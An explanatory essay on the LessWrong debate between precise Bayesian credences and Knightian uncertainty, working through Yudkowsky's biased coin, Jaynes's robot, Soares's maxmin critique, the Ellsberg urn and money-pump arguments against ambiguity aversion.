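# The LessWrong debate over Knightian uncertainty and single-number credences

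## The biased coin and the case for a single probability

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning, decision theory and artificial intelligence. It grew out of the Sequences, a series of essays that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the late 2000s. In them, Yudkowsky argues that an ideal reasoner has a probability for every question, however little it knows, and chooses whatever does best on average by those probabilities. Many readers came to agree. A commenter in *Seq Rerun When (Not) To Use Probabilities*, one of a later series of threads discussing the essays again, remembered the Sequences as somewhat controversial in their day and thought most of their content was now "essentially taken for granted". Other writers on the forum disagree with Yudkowsky on this point, arguing that some uncertainty is too ill-defined for one number and that a reasoner who admits this needs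 a different way of choosing.

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The expected utility of an option is the average of its utilities, each weighted by its probability. If an option has a utility of 10 when it rains and 0 when it stays dry, someone whose credence in rain is 0.3 gives it an expected utility of 3. Precise Bayesianism is the view that a rational agent has a single credence in each claim, updates it by Bayes's rule and maximizes expected utility. To apply Bayes's rule, the agent multiplies the credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence given that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they total 1.

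Opponents use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for uncertainty too ill-defined for a single probability. They usually model it with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that represents one agent's beliefs. Suppose the distributions put the chance of rain anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. The option above then has expected utilities ranging from 2 to 5, and the agent needs a further rule for choosing, such as comparing options by their lowest expected utility.

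The term "Knightian uncertainty" comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Knight may not have held the view now named after him. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) cites LeRoy and Singell (1987), who read Knight as thinking that people have what amount to precise subjective probabilities in both cases. If that reading is right, nobody should cite Knight as an authority for credal sets.

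### The coin under the hand

Yudkowsky retells the standard example for the single-number view in *Probability is in the Mind* (2008). Someone hands you a coin and tells you that it is biased, but not which way or how strongly. You know nothing else about it. You flip the coin and cover it before you can see the result. Is your probability of heads 0.5?

A frequentist, who takes probabilities to be long-run frequencies, refuses to say that the probability of heads is 0.5. That would mean the ratio of heads to tails approaches one to one over endless flips. All anyone knows about this coin is that its ratio does not, so 0.5 is the only answer known to be wrong. The Bayesian in the example says 0.5 without hesitating, and has two reasons.

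One argument for a single probability is that probability describes a state of information. The coin under your hand has already landed, so the uncertainty is in your knowledge of it. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that flips coins and gets heads half the time, and a sharp-eyed robot that watches the machine prepare each flip and predicts the result with 90% accuracy. Asking whether the real probability is 50% or 90% is a mistake, because the robot and a human bystander have different information.

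A card puzzle in the same post illustrates this with exact numbers. Yudkowsky holds two cards from a pack of four, the aces and twos of hearts and spades, so there are six possible pairs. If you ask whether he has at least one ace and he says yes, that rules out only the pair of twos. Five pairs remain, one of which is both aces, so the probability of two aces is 1/5. If you ask instead whether he has the ace of spades and he says yes, three pairs remain and the probability is 1/3. The answers differ because the probability depends on what you have learned. The second yes tells you more, since its prior probability was only 1/2, compared with 5/6 for the first. This resolves the apparent paradox that learning he has at least one ace gives 1/5, even though any ace he holds must be a heart or a spade and a yes about either one would give 1/3.

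The Bayesian's other reason concerns bets, and Yudkowsky mentions it only briefly. He refers to theorems under which anyone who handles partial knowledge in some other way will make "stupid bets". The simplest case is a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose one ticket pays $1 on heads and another pays $1 on tails. Someone who would pay 60 cents for either ticket can end up paying $1.20 for a certain dollar. Prices that match probabilities add up to a dollar, which prevents this loss.

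In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether the coin might really come up heads 80% of the time, even if we have to work with 50% until we find out. Another replied with an argument from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. If every possible throw is coloured black when it leads to heads and white when it leads to tails, the colours mix so finely that the smallest change in the throw crosses many borders. Someone who knew the exact throw would know its colour, but everyone else sees grey, and the shade of grey is their probability. This rules out the 80% as a property of the coin itself. But when the coin's bias is unknown, nobody knows the shade either. The example then depends mostly on the reply's appeal to symmetry, which is that nothing we know favours heads over tails, so each gets a probability of one half.

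### Jaynes's robot

Yudkowsky credits Jaynes with the whole outlook, including the name for the frequentist's error, the mind projection fallacy. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), Jaynes describes two forms of the error. In the first, people mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature, as when statisticians treat "random" as a property that data have, just as objects have mass. In the second, people take their own ignorance as evidence that nature is indeterminate.

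Physics Today's review of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes's main book, places him in an "objective degree-of-belief" school, for which the information, not personal taste, fixes the number. Jaynes (2003) reaches this view by designing a robot that reasons from incomplete evidence and listing the requirements it must satisfy. The robot must agree qualitatively with common sense, reach the same result by every valid route, use all the relevant evidence it has, and assign the same plausibilities whenever its state of knowledge is the same, apart perhaps from the labels on the propositions. This last requirement is the source of the claim that given information permits only one correct prior, the probability distribution a reasoner starts from. It also gives the answer for the coin, because swapping the words "heads" and "tails" leaves your knowledge unchanged. The two must therefore be equally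 plausible, and since they add up to 1, each is 0.5.

Before all of this, Jaynes's first requirement is that a real number represents each degree of plausibility. He gives two reasons. The first is that the robot's brain is a physical device, so it has to store a plausibility as a definite physical quantity, such as a voltage. The second is that he sees no way to build a consistent theory without something equivalent. The first reason is weak, because a machine that can store one voltage can store two, which is enough for the ends of an interval. On the second, Jaynes acknowledges in the comments that close the chapter that the problem is simplest with one number, and that he is "in no way asserting" that plausibilities in human minds have a unique numerical measure. He is investigating whether such a scheme can work in the robot without contradiction.

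So Jaynes assumes precision, and his result, which builds on a 1946 theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, depends on that assumption. In the preface to an earlier draft of the book, Jaynes (1995) states that if real numbers represent degrees of plausibility, then the ordinary rules of probability are the only consistent rules for inference. The theorem rules out other ways of combining single numbers, but an agent who reasons with a set of distributions, each of which obeys the rules, hasn't broken any of them.

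Jaynes considers theories that only rank propositions as more or less plausible, and reports that they are no simpler or more general and eventually lead to the same results. But a ranking leads back to single numbers only if it is complete, meaning that for any two propositions, either one is more plausible or they are equally plausible. Someone with a credal set rejects completeness. If their distributions give heads probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, they don't rank heads above, below or equal to rolling a five or six with a fair die. Jaynes discusses such people, whom he calls "holdouts", in an appendix section.

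Some have tried to derive the single number rather than assume it. The LessWrong post *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* announced a new uniqueness theorem meant to strengthen Jaynes's case. According to *Probability theory does not extend logic*, a page on the blog Bayesium, the single number in that theorem follows from requiring the extended logic to keep various properties of ordinary propositional logic. The same page identifies the single number as the point where rival theories depart from Cox; Dempster-Shafer theory, for example, uses a pair. A derivation is worth more than a stipulation, but holdouts can still ask why reasoning from poor evidence should keep all of those properties.

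### Recording how firm a credence is

One complaint about single-number credences is that they discard information. Your credence that a well-tested penny will land heads is 0.5, and your credence that there was once life on Mars may also be 0.5, but the two states of mind are very different. Jaynes answered this complaint with the A_p distribution, which the LessWrong post *The Ap Distribution* explains for a wider audience.

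For a claim A, let A_p be the odd proposition "whatever other evidence turns up, my probability for A is p". By definition P(A | A_p, E) = p for any further evidence E. The agent spreads its belief over the possible values of p, and its credence in A is the average:

P(A) = ∫ p · P(A_p) dp

If you know a coin is fair, you put all your weight on p = 0.5, where p is the chance of heads, and no run of heads will change your credence. If you know it is completely biased but don't know which way, you put half the weight on p = 0 and half on p = 1. Your credence in heads is again 0.5, but a single flip will move it permanently to 0 or 1. An intermediate case is a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Your credence in heads starts at 0.5. After one head, Bayes's rule puts weight 0.8 on the heads-favouring hypothesis, and your credence that the next flip lands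 heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After one tail, it would have been 0.32. These two credences must average to 0.5, because an agent who expected its credence to rise should have raised it already.

This is a good reply to the complaint about lost information. A precise Bayesian can tell the three coins apart and will act differently on them when there is a chance to learn, for instance by paying to see a test flip. For a single bet on the next flip, only the average matters, so the three coins are interchangeable. People who avoid unknown odds want to treat the coins differently even for that single bet.

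The distribution also requires exact weights. If you put 0.6 instead of 0.5 on the heads-favouring hypothesis, the credence in heads moves to 0.56. If your evidence doesn't settle which weights to use, the precise Bayesian will tell you to spread belief over the weights too and average again, which always gives a single number. Defenders of credal sets deny that you have to take the average.

### From "in the mind" to "one number"

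The coin example works against the frequentist. It shows that someone can have a sensible probability for a single event that has already happened, even if they know the coin's long-run frequency is different. Somebody with a credal set can agree with all of this, because their set describes their own information, not the coin. They would commit the mind projection fallacy if they claimed that the event itself had no definite odds because they couldn't find any, but their view doesn't require that claim.

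Symmetry is also compatible with both positions. Suppose your set of distributions gives heads a probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Tails then has the same range, so swapping the labels changes nothing, and you favour neither side of the coin, as Jaynes and Yudkowsky ask. Symmetry implies a probability of 0.5 only if you already accept that there is a single probability.

A simple Dutch book also falls short, because it works on people who will buy and sell a ticket at the same price. Somebody with the 0.2 to 0.8 set might buy the heads ticket only at 20 cents or less and sell it only at 80 cents or more, and do the same with tails. Buying both costs them at most 40 cents for a certain dollar, and selling both brings in at least $1.60 against a debt of one dollar, so these trades don't expose them to a sure loss. But if they are offered each ticket separately at 45 cents, they may refuse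 both and miss a certain profit of 10 cents.

### Yudkowsky's limits on stating numbers

In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, published four months after the coin post, Yudkowsky advises people against making up probabilities in most cases. For example, a fielder trying to catch a ball shouldn't compute a distribution over landing spots. His rule of thumb is that "Numbers should come from numbers", because putting a figure on a gut feeling makes it seem more authoritative than it is. *The Credence Assumption*, an essay critical of single-number credences, collects passages that give the impression that he wants a figure attached to everything, including his remark that Bayesian theorems are "provably unique because they are laws".

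Yudkowsky's example is a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The speaker put the chance of an error in the papers used to show that the collider was safe at no less than 1 in 1,000, and the chance that it would destroy the world if there was an error at no less than 1 in 1,000. The speaker thought the combined risk, at least one in a million, was enough reason to leave the collider off. Yudkowsky objects to the figures, though not to the argument that the papers could be wrong. The figures suggest that another physics paper might lower them, when the same worry would apply to any paper. He would rather debate a general rule about banning experiments whose safety arguments are less than certain.

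Yudkowsky then admits to an inconsistency of his own. A device with a well-defined one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the collider. Yet he couldn't make a million statements as secure as "the collider is safe" and expect to be wrong only about once. Somebody who distrusted unknown odds would fear the collider more. Yudkowsky leaves the inconsistency unresolved because forcing the two judgements to agree wouldn't make either more accurate.

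All of this is consistent with an ideal reasoner having a single probability. The fielder's choices among gambles on the ball must still fit some consistent set of probabilities, or the fielder will accept sure losses or refuse sure gains. *Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, makes the same point about the theorems in general. They require people to act as if they were maximizing expected value, but not to write the probabilities down. Yudkowsky thinks the right probability is well defined even if no human, and perhaps no superintelligence, has enough computing power to calculate it. His opponents think the evidence might not determine a single probability even with unlimited computing power.

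## Sir Percy's coin bets and the case against the maxmin rule

In 2014 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who shares Yudkowsky's view of probability, talked at a Stanford workshop with a friend who refused to put a probability on the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation. Soares gave his usual reply that, whatever you call your uncertainty, you have to turn it into a credence when you act. The friend agreed that this is true for anyone who maximizes expected utility, but said he didn't do that. Soares read up on the alternative and wrote four LessWrong posts about it, in which he calls the friend "Sir Percy". The last, *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), explains why he rejects the alternative.

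Percy follows the maxmin rule, which Soares calls the MMEU (maximizing minimum expected utility) rule. He calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in his credal set, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

### The two bets

Someone has tossed a coin that may be weighted. Percy will commit only to a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. He can pay 50 cents for a bet that returns $1.10 if the coin landed heads, and 50 cents for another that returns $1.10 if it landed tails. The stakes are small enough to treat each cent as one unit of utility.

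For someone with a credence of p in heads, the heads bet is worth 110p − 50 cents on average and the tails bet is worth 110(1 − p) − 50. These add up to 10 whatever p is, so at least one of the bets is worth 5 cents or more, and no credence makes it best to refuse both. A precise Bayesian accepts the heads bet if p is above 5/11 (about 0.45), the tails bet if p is below 6/11 (about 0.55), and either one if p is in between.

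Percy refuses each bet when it is offered alone, because refusing costs nothing and each bet loses money on average in its worst case. The heads bet does worst when the probability of heads is 0.4, where it returns an average of 44 cents for a price of 50, a loss of 6 cents. The tails bet does worst at 0.6, with the same loss. He accepts the two bets together, because he then pays $1.00 and collects $1.10 whether the coin is heads or tails.

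Soares asks him, "Why ain't you rich?" Percy answers that he does pocket the 10 cents when both bets are on offer, and that in the worst case he does better than a Bayesian. Soares replies that life seldom offers both bets, since taking one action usually means losing the chance to take another. That's true, but it doesn't settle who is richer. If the coin favours tails, a Bayesian who bought the heads bet should expect to lose. To say that the Bayesian wins on average, you need a probability for each possible weighting, which is what Percy declines to supply. (A commenter got around this by letting a fair coin choose the bet, which makes it worth 5 cents at any weighting.)

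### Where the rule comes from

Soares credits the maxmin rule to the Swedish philosophers Gärdenfors and Sahlin. In *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (reprinted 1988), they describe a Miss Julie who can bet on three tennis matches. In Soares's retelling, she knows that the players in the first are evenly matched and knows nothing about those in the second. In the third, she knows that either Anabel or Zara is far better, but not which. Her credence that a given player wins is 0.5 in every match, so a strict Bayesian has to treat three even-money bets alike. Most people would rather bet on the first match. This preference for known odds over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion, and the Ellsberg urn is its best-known example. Gärdenfors and Sahlin hold that two situations can be the same in every respect a strict Bayesian considers relevant and still motivate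 different decisions.

The mathematics came from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), value an option f by

J(f) = min { ∫ u(f) dP : P in C }

where C is the set of probability distributions, u(f) is the utility f yields in each state of the world, and the integral is f's expected utility under P. They prove that a person ranks options by J exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. Several are familiar from expected utility theory, including that the person can compare any two options and that the comparisons are transitive.

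The theories disagree about the axiom of independence, which in its usual form requires that mixing the same third option into two others never changes how they rank. Percy's preferences violate it. He values the heads bet and the tails bet equally, at −6 cents. If half of each is replaced with half a tails bet, the first becomes half a heads bet and half a tails bet, which together cost 50 cents and return 55 for certain, while the second is still a tails bet worth −6 cents. He now prefers the first, because the tails bet hedges the heads bet. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third option has the same value however the uncertainty resolves, since such an option can't hedge anything. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

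Percy's choices therefore follow a consistent system. But the theorem derives the set C from his preferences, so it doesn't help him decide which distributions his evidence supports.

### "Cashing out" a credence

Before arguing against the maxmin rule, Soares asks whether Knightian uncertainty is a special kind of uncertainty. He thinks the label covers several ordinary limitations of a Bayesian with a finite mind, and he discusses two.

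One is a failure of prediction, where the future may depend on a "black swan", an event so far from anything you considered that it ruins your forecast. Soares's example is whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years. He supposes a credence of 0.5, then asks whether developments nobody has thought of would, on average, make a cure more or less likely. He adjusts his credence if he can tell. Otherwise he keeps it at 0.5, but expects it to change a great deal and puts more value on gathering information.

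The other is a failure of introspection. Soares would say that a Tyrannosaurus skeleton is probably between 66 and 67 million years old, but he has no idea in which minute the animal was born. Yet with a gun to your head, he writes, "you cash out your credences". If the survival of the world depended on naming the minute that splits his credence in half, he would name one as best he could.

The advice about black swans is sound, and Percy could follow all of it. But the step from "I can't tell which way to adjust" to "I stay at 0.5" relies on the same symmetry as Yudkowsky's coin, and a credal set can have that symmetry too. The dinosaur game shows that you may have to name a minute, but not that you need a single distribution to do so, since a maxmin user can also rank the minutes and pick one. Soares acknowledges this gap when he says that you must express your uncertainty as a single distribution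 unless you refuse to maximize expected utility. The argument from action therefore can't persuade Percy until something else has discredited his rule.

### Suspicion of the bookmaker

Some of the appeal of Percy's behaviour comes from the risk that the person offering a bet knows more than you do, which has nothing to do with credal sets. Soares says that if a cheerful bookmaker offers you even money on Zara, you should laugh and lower your credence that she'll win, because the bookmaker may know who the better player is. A commenter on *Knightian uncertainty* made the same point with a coin. If someone flips it and looks at the result, your credence in heads is 0.5, but you would be foolish to let them bet against you on whichever side they like.

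Slight suspicion of the seller is enough to reproduce Percy's whole pattern. If the offer of a heads bet lowers your credence in heads from 0.5 to 0.45, the bet's expected value falls from a gain of 5 cents to a loss of half a cent. The same happens with tails. You refuse each bet when it comes alone but accept the pair, because together they earn you 10 cents whatever the seller knows. The economist Stephen Morris gives a more general version in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*. He shows that if two people start from different priors and each has private information, both will bet on an event at good enough odds and against it at good enough odds, and will refuse the odds in between. Someone with a wide credal set bets in much the same way.

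Soares adds other explanations. People dislike risk even when they know the odds, and they may dread sitting through a lopsided match that they have already lost. A Bayesian also expects the three matches to look different, so they should feel different, even if the chance of winning the bet is the same in each.

Soares accepts that people may still dislike ambiguity after these explanations, but several commenters doubted that any such dislike was left to explain. Percy's rule does make him refuse at least one bet that a suspicious Bayesian would accept, when the bookmaker lets you pick the side. Knowing the coin's weighting then no longer helps the bookmaker, unless they can predict your pick.

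### Paranoid Perry and Cautious Caul

Percy had claimed that no Bayesian could share his preferences. Soares answers by building two who do.

Paranoid Perry believes that nature sets the coin's probability of heads, anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, after he has chosen his bet, and always to his disadvantage. If he bets on only one side, he therefore expects that side to have a probability of 0.4. He refuses each bet on its own but accepts the two together, and by his own beliefs he is maximizing expected utility. No single credence in heads fits his behaviour because, for him, the probability of heads depends on what he does. His beliefs are odd, especially because the coin has already landed and nature would have to change the past or foresee his choice.

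Cautious Caul thinks that every weighting from 0.4 to 0.6 is real, each in its own part of the world with its own copy of Caul. He cares only about the copy with the worst odds. He too maximizes expected utility, but his utility is that copy's expected winnings, whereas a normal gambler's is the money itself.

Soares tests Perry and Caul on the match between Anabel and Zara, in which the better player would win 99 times out of 100. A bookmaker offers odds of 2 to 1 on whichever woman they choose. An ordinary Bayesian with a credence of 0.5 expects to gain 50 cents on each dollar staked. Perry and Caul consider the case where they have picked the weaker player and expect to lose 97 cents, so they decline. At 100 to 1, Caul accepts, because a 1% chance of winning $100 outweighs a 99% chance of losing $1 by a cent. His caution applies to the odds, so he will risk losing the dollar if his expected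 gain is positive in the worst case.

Soares then argues that Perry and Caul are mad, and that Percy, who acts as they do, is no better. This doesn't refute Percy, because two people can make the same choices for different reasons, and Percy never said that nature was out to get him. Nehring (2016), writing about models of ambiguity including Gilboa and Schmeidler's, argues that a formal representation describes a class of behaviour without explaining it, and that what lies behind behaviour can't be formally inferred from the behaviour alone. For the same reason, Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't show that Percy has a set of distributions in his head.

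The redescription also creates a problem for Soares. If probabilities may depend on the agent's choice and utilities on the worst of several worlds, then many strange patterns of choice count as maximizing expected utility, and it means less to say that rational agents maximize it. A fair challenge to Percy remains, because he doesn't believe that the odds will turn against whichever bet he picks and so needs a reason for choosing as if they would.

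### Does the rule make anyone cautious?

Soares's other objections concern what the rule does, and some of them depend on how Percy uses his credal set, which is not the only way to use one. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* derives two rankings from the same set. One ranks f at least as high as g when f's lowest expected utility is at least as high as g's, and the other does so only when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution. A decision rule close to the second is maximality, on which you prefer one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. The heads bet on Percy's coin is worth anything from −6 to +16 cents, so maximality permits him to take it or leave it, but it requires him to take the pair of bets over nothing.

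Soares uses the Game of Drawers to answer people who are drawn to maxmin because it sounds safe. You face one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must choose drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (average: $3) | $2 for certain |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (average: $5) | $10 for certain |

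Percy has Knightian uncertainty about the box but accepts the odds inside the drawers. Both drawers are worth least in Box 1, where A averages $3 and B pays $2. Following the maxmin rule, he chooses A, and 99 times out of 100 he loses $1,000. Soares expects that most people would choose B.

The example rebuts anyone who recommends maxmin as a way to avoid disaster. It does less to show that maxmin is worse than Bayesianism. Let q be the probability of Box 1. Drawer A is then worth 5 − 2q dollars on average and drawer B 10 − 8q, so A is better whenever q is above 5/6. A Bayesian who is 90% sure of facing Box 1, and who values every dollar equally, makes the same gamble as Percy. Percy makes it only if his credal set includes values above 5/6; with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 he would choose B. Maximality, with q anywhere from 0 to 1, permits both drawers, so it doesn't require its users to gamble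 or to take the safe money.

Soares himself builds caution into the utilities. He compares a certain $100 with a roll of a thousand-sided die that costs you $898 if it lands on 1 and pays $101 otherwise. The roll is worth slightly more on average (a tenth of a cent, though Soares says a dollar), but he would still take the $100, because losing $898 hurts more than the extra dollar helps. If the same figures were units of utility, he would roll the die, because they would already account for how much the loss hurts.

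Percy can use this recipe too, because the maxmin formula includes a utility function. If he has $10,000 and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, drawer A has a negative value relative to his present position in both boxes, so he picks B. He would also agree with Soares about the die, whose odds are known. The recipe therefore gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

Risk aversion can't explain Percy's original bets either. Soares describes a version where each bet costs $1,000,000 and returns $2,000,001. He says he would refuse either bet alone, because losing a million dollars would ruin him, but would accept both together for a sure dollar. That is a good Bayesian reason to refuse a million-dollar bet, but Percy still refuses when the stakes are 50 cents, where almost nobody's utility function is curved enough to matter.

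### A billion to one on a finished match

Percy might say that the rule at least expresses humility about his own credences. Soares supposes that Anabel and Zara have already played, and that a trusted friend gives you a complicated logical formula that is true if Anabel won and false if she lost. You haven't finished working it out. A perfect reasoner would have a credence of either 0 or 1, but you don't know which. If you put both values in your credal set, the worst case is that whichever woman you back has certainly lost, so under the maxmin rule you would turn down odds of a billion to one on the player of your choice.

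This is absurd, but the first mistake is in how the set was built. It should contain the credences your present evidence supports, not those you might have after more thought. The same method would give {0, 1} for Percy's coin, which has also landed, yet he uses 0.4 to 0.6. If his set for the match ran from 0.01 to 0.99, he would readily accept a bet at a billion to one.

Still, some of the objection applies to credal sets in general. Someone with the set {0, 1} who follows maximality *may* accept the bet but doesn't have to, and most people would think you ought to accept a billion to one on a player of your choice. Maxmin makes the problem worse by requiring refusal. Anyone who uses sets has to keep them from growing so wide that no odds are good enough.

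### Which uncertainty is Knightian?

Soares's main objection is that the maxmin rule requires you to see part of your uncertainty as a feature of the world. Perry thinks nature controls that part, and Caul thinks it consists of real places. Soares sees no other way to justify treating it differently from the rest. But a set of distributions can describe a person's evidence, just as a single distribution can, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms contain no reference to a hostile nature. The objection succeeds against Perry and Caul, but it applies to Percy only if he must share their beliefs.

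Several commenters asked how to decide which uncertainty is Knightian, a related question that is harder for him. One answered that uncertainty is Knightian when you know nothing about the distribution, not even its shape. Another pointed out that this excludes Percy's coin, whose probability he can place between 0.4 and 0.6. A third suspected that people apply the label to whatever the bookmaker might already know, in which case it would again come down to suspicion of the bookmaker.

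The sharpest version of the argument treats the coin's weighting as one more unknown fact. Suppose someone has flipped the coin a quintillion times and a fraction A of the flips, between 0.4 and 0.6, came up heads. Percy knows neither A nor how the coin landed this time. Why should he assume the worst about A but not about the landing? If he assumed the worst about both, each bet would be worth −50 cents, and in general he could never accept any risk of a loss, however small. His rule gives sensible advice only if he distinguishes between the two unknowns, and it includes no basis for doing so.

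A commenter suggested where the line between Knightian and ordinary uncertainty might go. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could calculate an option's exact expected utility. A limited reasoner may be able to prove only that it lies between two bounds, and the gap between them would be Knightian. On this view, Knightian uncertainty is in the reasoner's head, where Soares says all uncertainty belongs, but it still has a different status from the chance of heads on a fair coin. The proposal is only a sketch, and the commenter thought most real ambiguity aversion might be a bias anyway.

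Anyone who uses credal sets has to draw some such line, because they must say which distributions go in. The line matters most under maxmin, where a single extreme distribution at the edge of the set can decide the choice. One can accept Knightian uncertainty and still distrust the maxmin rule. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* treats the uncertainty as real and calls choosing by the worst-case scenario tempting but problematic.

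Soares's one concession is that the maxmin rule may be a good heuristic for people, because they are overconfident, confuse what they expect with the best that could happen, and get less value from each extra unit of most goods. He still says an unbiased reasoner with correct utilities should maximize expected utility. He offers no evidence that people who use the maxmin rule do better, and the habit he describes differs from Percy's. He says that people asked for the worst case think of losing the bet. Someone who did that in the Game of Drawers would picture losing $1,000 and choose drawer B.

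## The Ellsberg urn and whether ambiguity aversion can be exploited

Soares's examples make the maxmin rule look odd, but they don't show that Percy loses anything by his own standards. Attempts to show that he does usually start from an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and you win a prize if you bet on its colour. Would you rather bet on red or on green? And would you rather bet on red-or-blue or on green-or-blue?

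Most people choose red over green, and then green-or-blue over red-or-blue. If you prefer red to green because you think it is more likely, then P(red) > P(green). Adding P(blue) to both sides gives P(red or blue) > P(green or blue), so you should have chosen red-or-blue.

The preferences contradict each other only if they are strict. A Bayesian with no reason to expect more green balls than blue gives each colour a probability of 1/3, is indifferent both times, and may break the ties however they like. Adding a 31st red ball removes the ties. Red-or-blue then wins with probability 61/91 and green-or-blue with 60/91, but some people still choose green-or-blue. They reject the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, that a choice between two bets shouldn't depend on cases where both pay the same. Both bets here win on blue, but blue still affects an ambiguity-averse person's choice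 because green and blue together make up a known 60 balls.

### Oriented intervals

Yudkowsky had written that leaving the Bayesian way always has a drawback. In 2012 a LessWrong user called "fool" replied with *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps*, which describes a method that makes the same choices most people make in the Ellsberg paradox and, fool claims, can't be exploited. The method gives each bet a pair of probabilities and picks the bet whose lower probability is greater.

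| Bet | First number | Second number | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Green | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Red or blue | 5/9 | 7/9 | 5/9 |
| Green or blue | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The pairs are "oriented" intervals because their order matters. Blue is 2/9 then 4/9 and green is 4/9 then 2/9, so the two add up to exactly 2/3. The width is a free choice, and Fool picked a moderate one as a compromise between assuming the worst and taking the average. With that width, Fool would prefer red to green until only 20 red balls were left.

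So far this is the maxmin rule with two distributions. An agent who follows it will pay up to $2 for a ticket that pays $9 on green and will sell one for no less than $4. Fool compares this to trading in boots, where a bet on red is a pair, a bet on green is two left boots and a bet on blue is two right boots. You would rather have the pair than two lefts, and two pairs (green-or-blue) than one left and three rights (red-or-blue). Nobody thinks it irrational to price a single boot at less than half a pair.

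A commenter answered that such an agent still misses out on free money. Suppose two people each own a ticket. One ticket pays $1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the other pays $1 with a probability somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4. A government offers each of them 10 cents to swap. Two Bayesians would swap and each be 10 cents richer, with nothing else changed, while two ambiguity-averse people would not swap. Fool replied by changing the first ticket's probability to exactly 1/4. Now the ambiguity-averse pair swap for the subsidy, and the Bayesian with the ambiguous ticket refuses because a Bayesian values that ticket at 50 cents. Missing a subsidy therefore doesn't prove irrationality unless people already agree on what the tickets are worth.

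### The coin Percy would pay not to see

A money pump is a more serious threat because it makes an agent give up, for no gain, what it could have kept for free. A comment on the first of Soares's posts describes a setup from which one could be built. A fair coin decides whether Percy gets his bet on heads or his bet on tails. Together the bets are worth 10 cents however his mysterious coin is weighted, so an even chance of getting either one is worth 5 cents, and Percy gladly accepts it. But once he sees how the fair coin landed, he has an ordinary bet on one side of the mysterious coin, with a worst case of −6 cents. He will cancel that bet if he is free to, whichever way the fair coin landed.

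Suppose Percy has the package and is about to see the fair coin, after which he may cancel. He can foresee that if he looks, he will cancel and end up with nothing. If someone offers to lock in the package for 1 cent before he looks, he pays and ends up with 4 cents on average. Had he looked and not cancelled, he would have averaged 5 cents and been 1 cent richer however the coins landed.

### Elga and Gustafsson's proof

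Percy's loss might be a quirk of the maxmin rule. Elga and Gustafsson prove that it isn't. Let H be a proposition with clearer odds and U one with less clear odds. Their agent has two preferences:

1. a bet on H over a bet on U, and
2. a bet against H over a bet against U.

The common choices from Ellsberg's urn fit this pattern if H is "the ball is red" and U is "the ball is green". A bet against red is a bet on green or blue, and a bet against green is a bet on red or blue.

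The main premise, Learning Elimination, is that once you have learned something, your ranking of two options depends only on what they yield in the cases that are still possible. If a lottery draws a number from 1 to 500 and you learn that it was 5 or 18, you can compare two tickets only by what they pay on those two numbers. You can accept this premise without accepting the sure-thing principle, which restricts your preferences before you learn anything. A proof that assumed the sure-thing principle would not persuade anyone who likes the common choices, which violate it.

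Let S be the proposition that H and U have the same truth value. In the urn, a ball can't be both red and green, so S is true exactly when the ball is blue. Suppose the agent is about to learn whether the ball is blue.

If the ball is blue, bets on red and on green both lose, while bets on red-or-blue and on green-or-blue both win, so the agent is indifferent within each pair. If the ball isn't blue, a ticket on green-or-blue becomes a ticket on green, and one on red-or-blue becomes a ticket on red. Because the agent's preferences are complete, the agent must now either prefer red to green or find green at least as good as red.

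- If they find green at least as good, they started out preferring red to green but will give up that preference whatever they learn.
- If they prefer red, they must also prefer red-or-blue to green-or-blue. They started out with the opposite preference, and will give that up whatever they learn.

Elga and Gustafsson call this a preference reversal and turn it into a pump by adding small penalties. Someone who uses the maxmin rule with the two distributions in the table, and applies Bayes's rule to each, will prefer red to green after learning that the ball isn't blue. The probability of red is then 3/7 or 3/5 and the probability of green is 4/7 or 2/5, so red has the higher minimum.

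Suppose this person has a $9 ticket on green-or-blue and owes a 1-cent fee on it. They can pay a second cent to keep the ticket for good. Otherwise they will hear whether the ball is blue and may then swap the ticket for one on red-or-blue that carries no fee. If the ball is blue, both tickets win and the swap saves a cent. If it isn't, the red-or-blue ticket is worth at least $3.86 and the green-or-blue ticket at least $3.60. They know they would swap either way. Before they hear, though, the red-or-blue ticket is worth only $5 to them and their own is worth nearly $6, so they pay the second cent. They could have kept the same ticket for one cent in total by hearing the news and refusing to swap.

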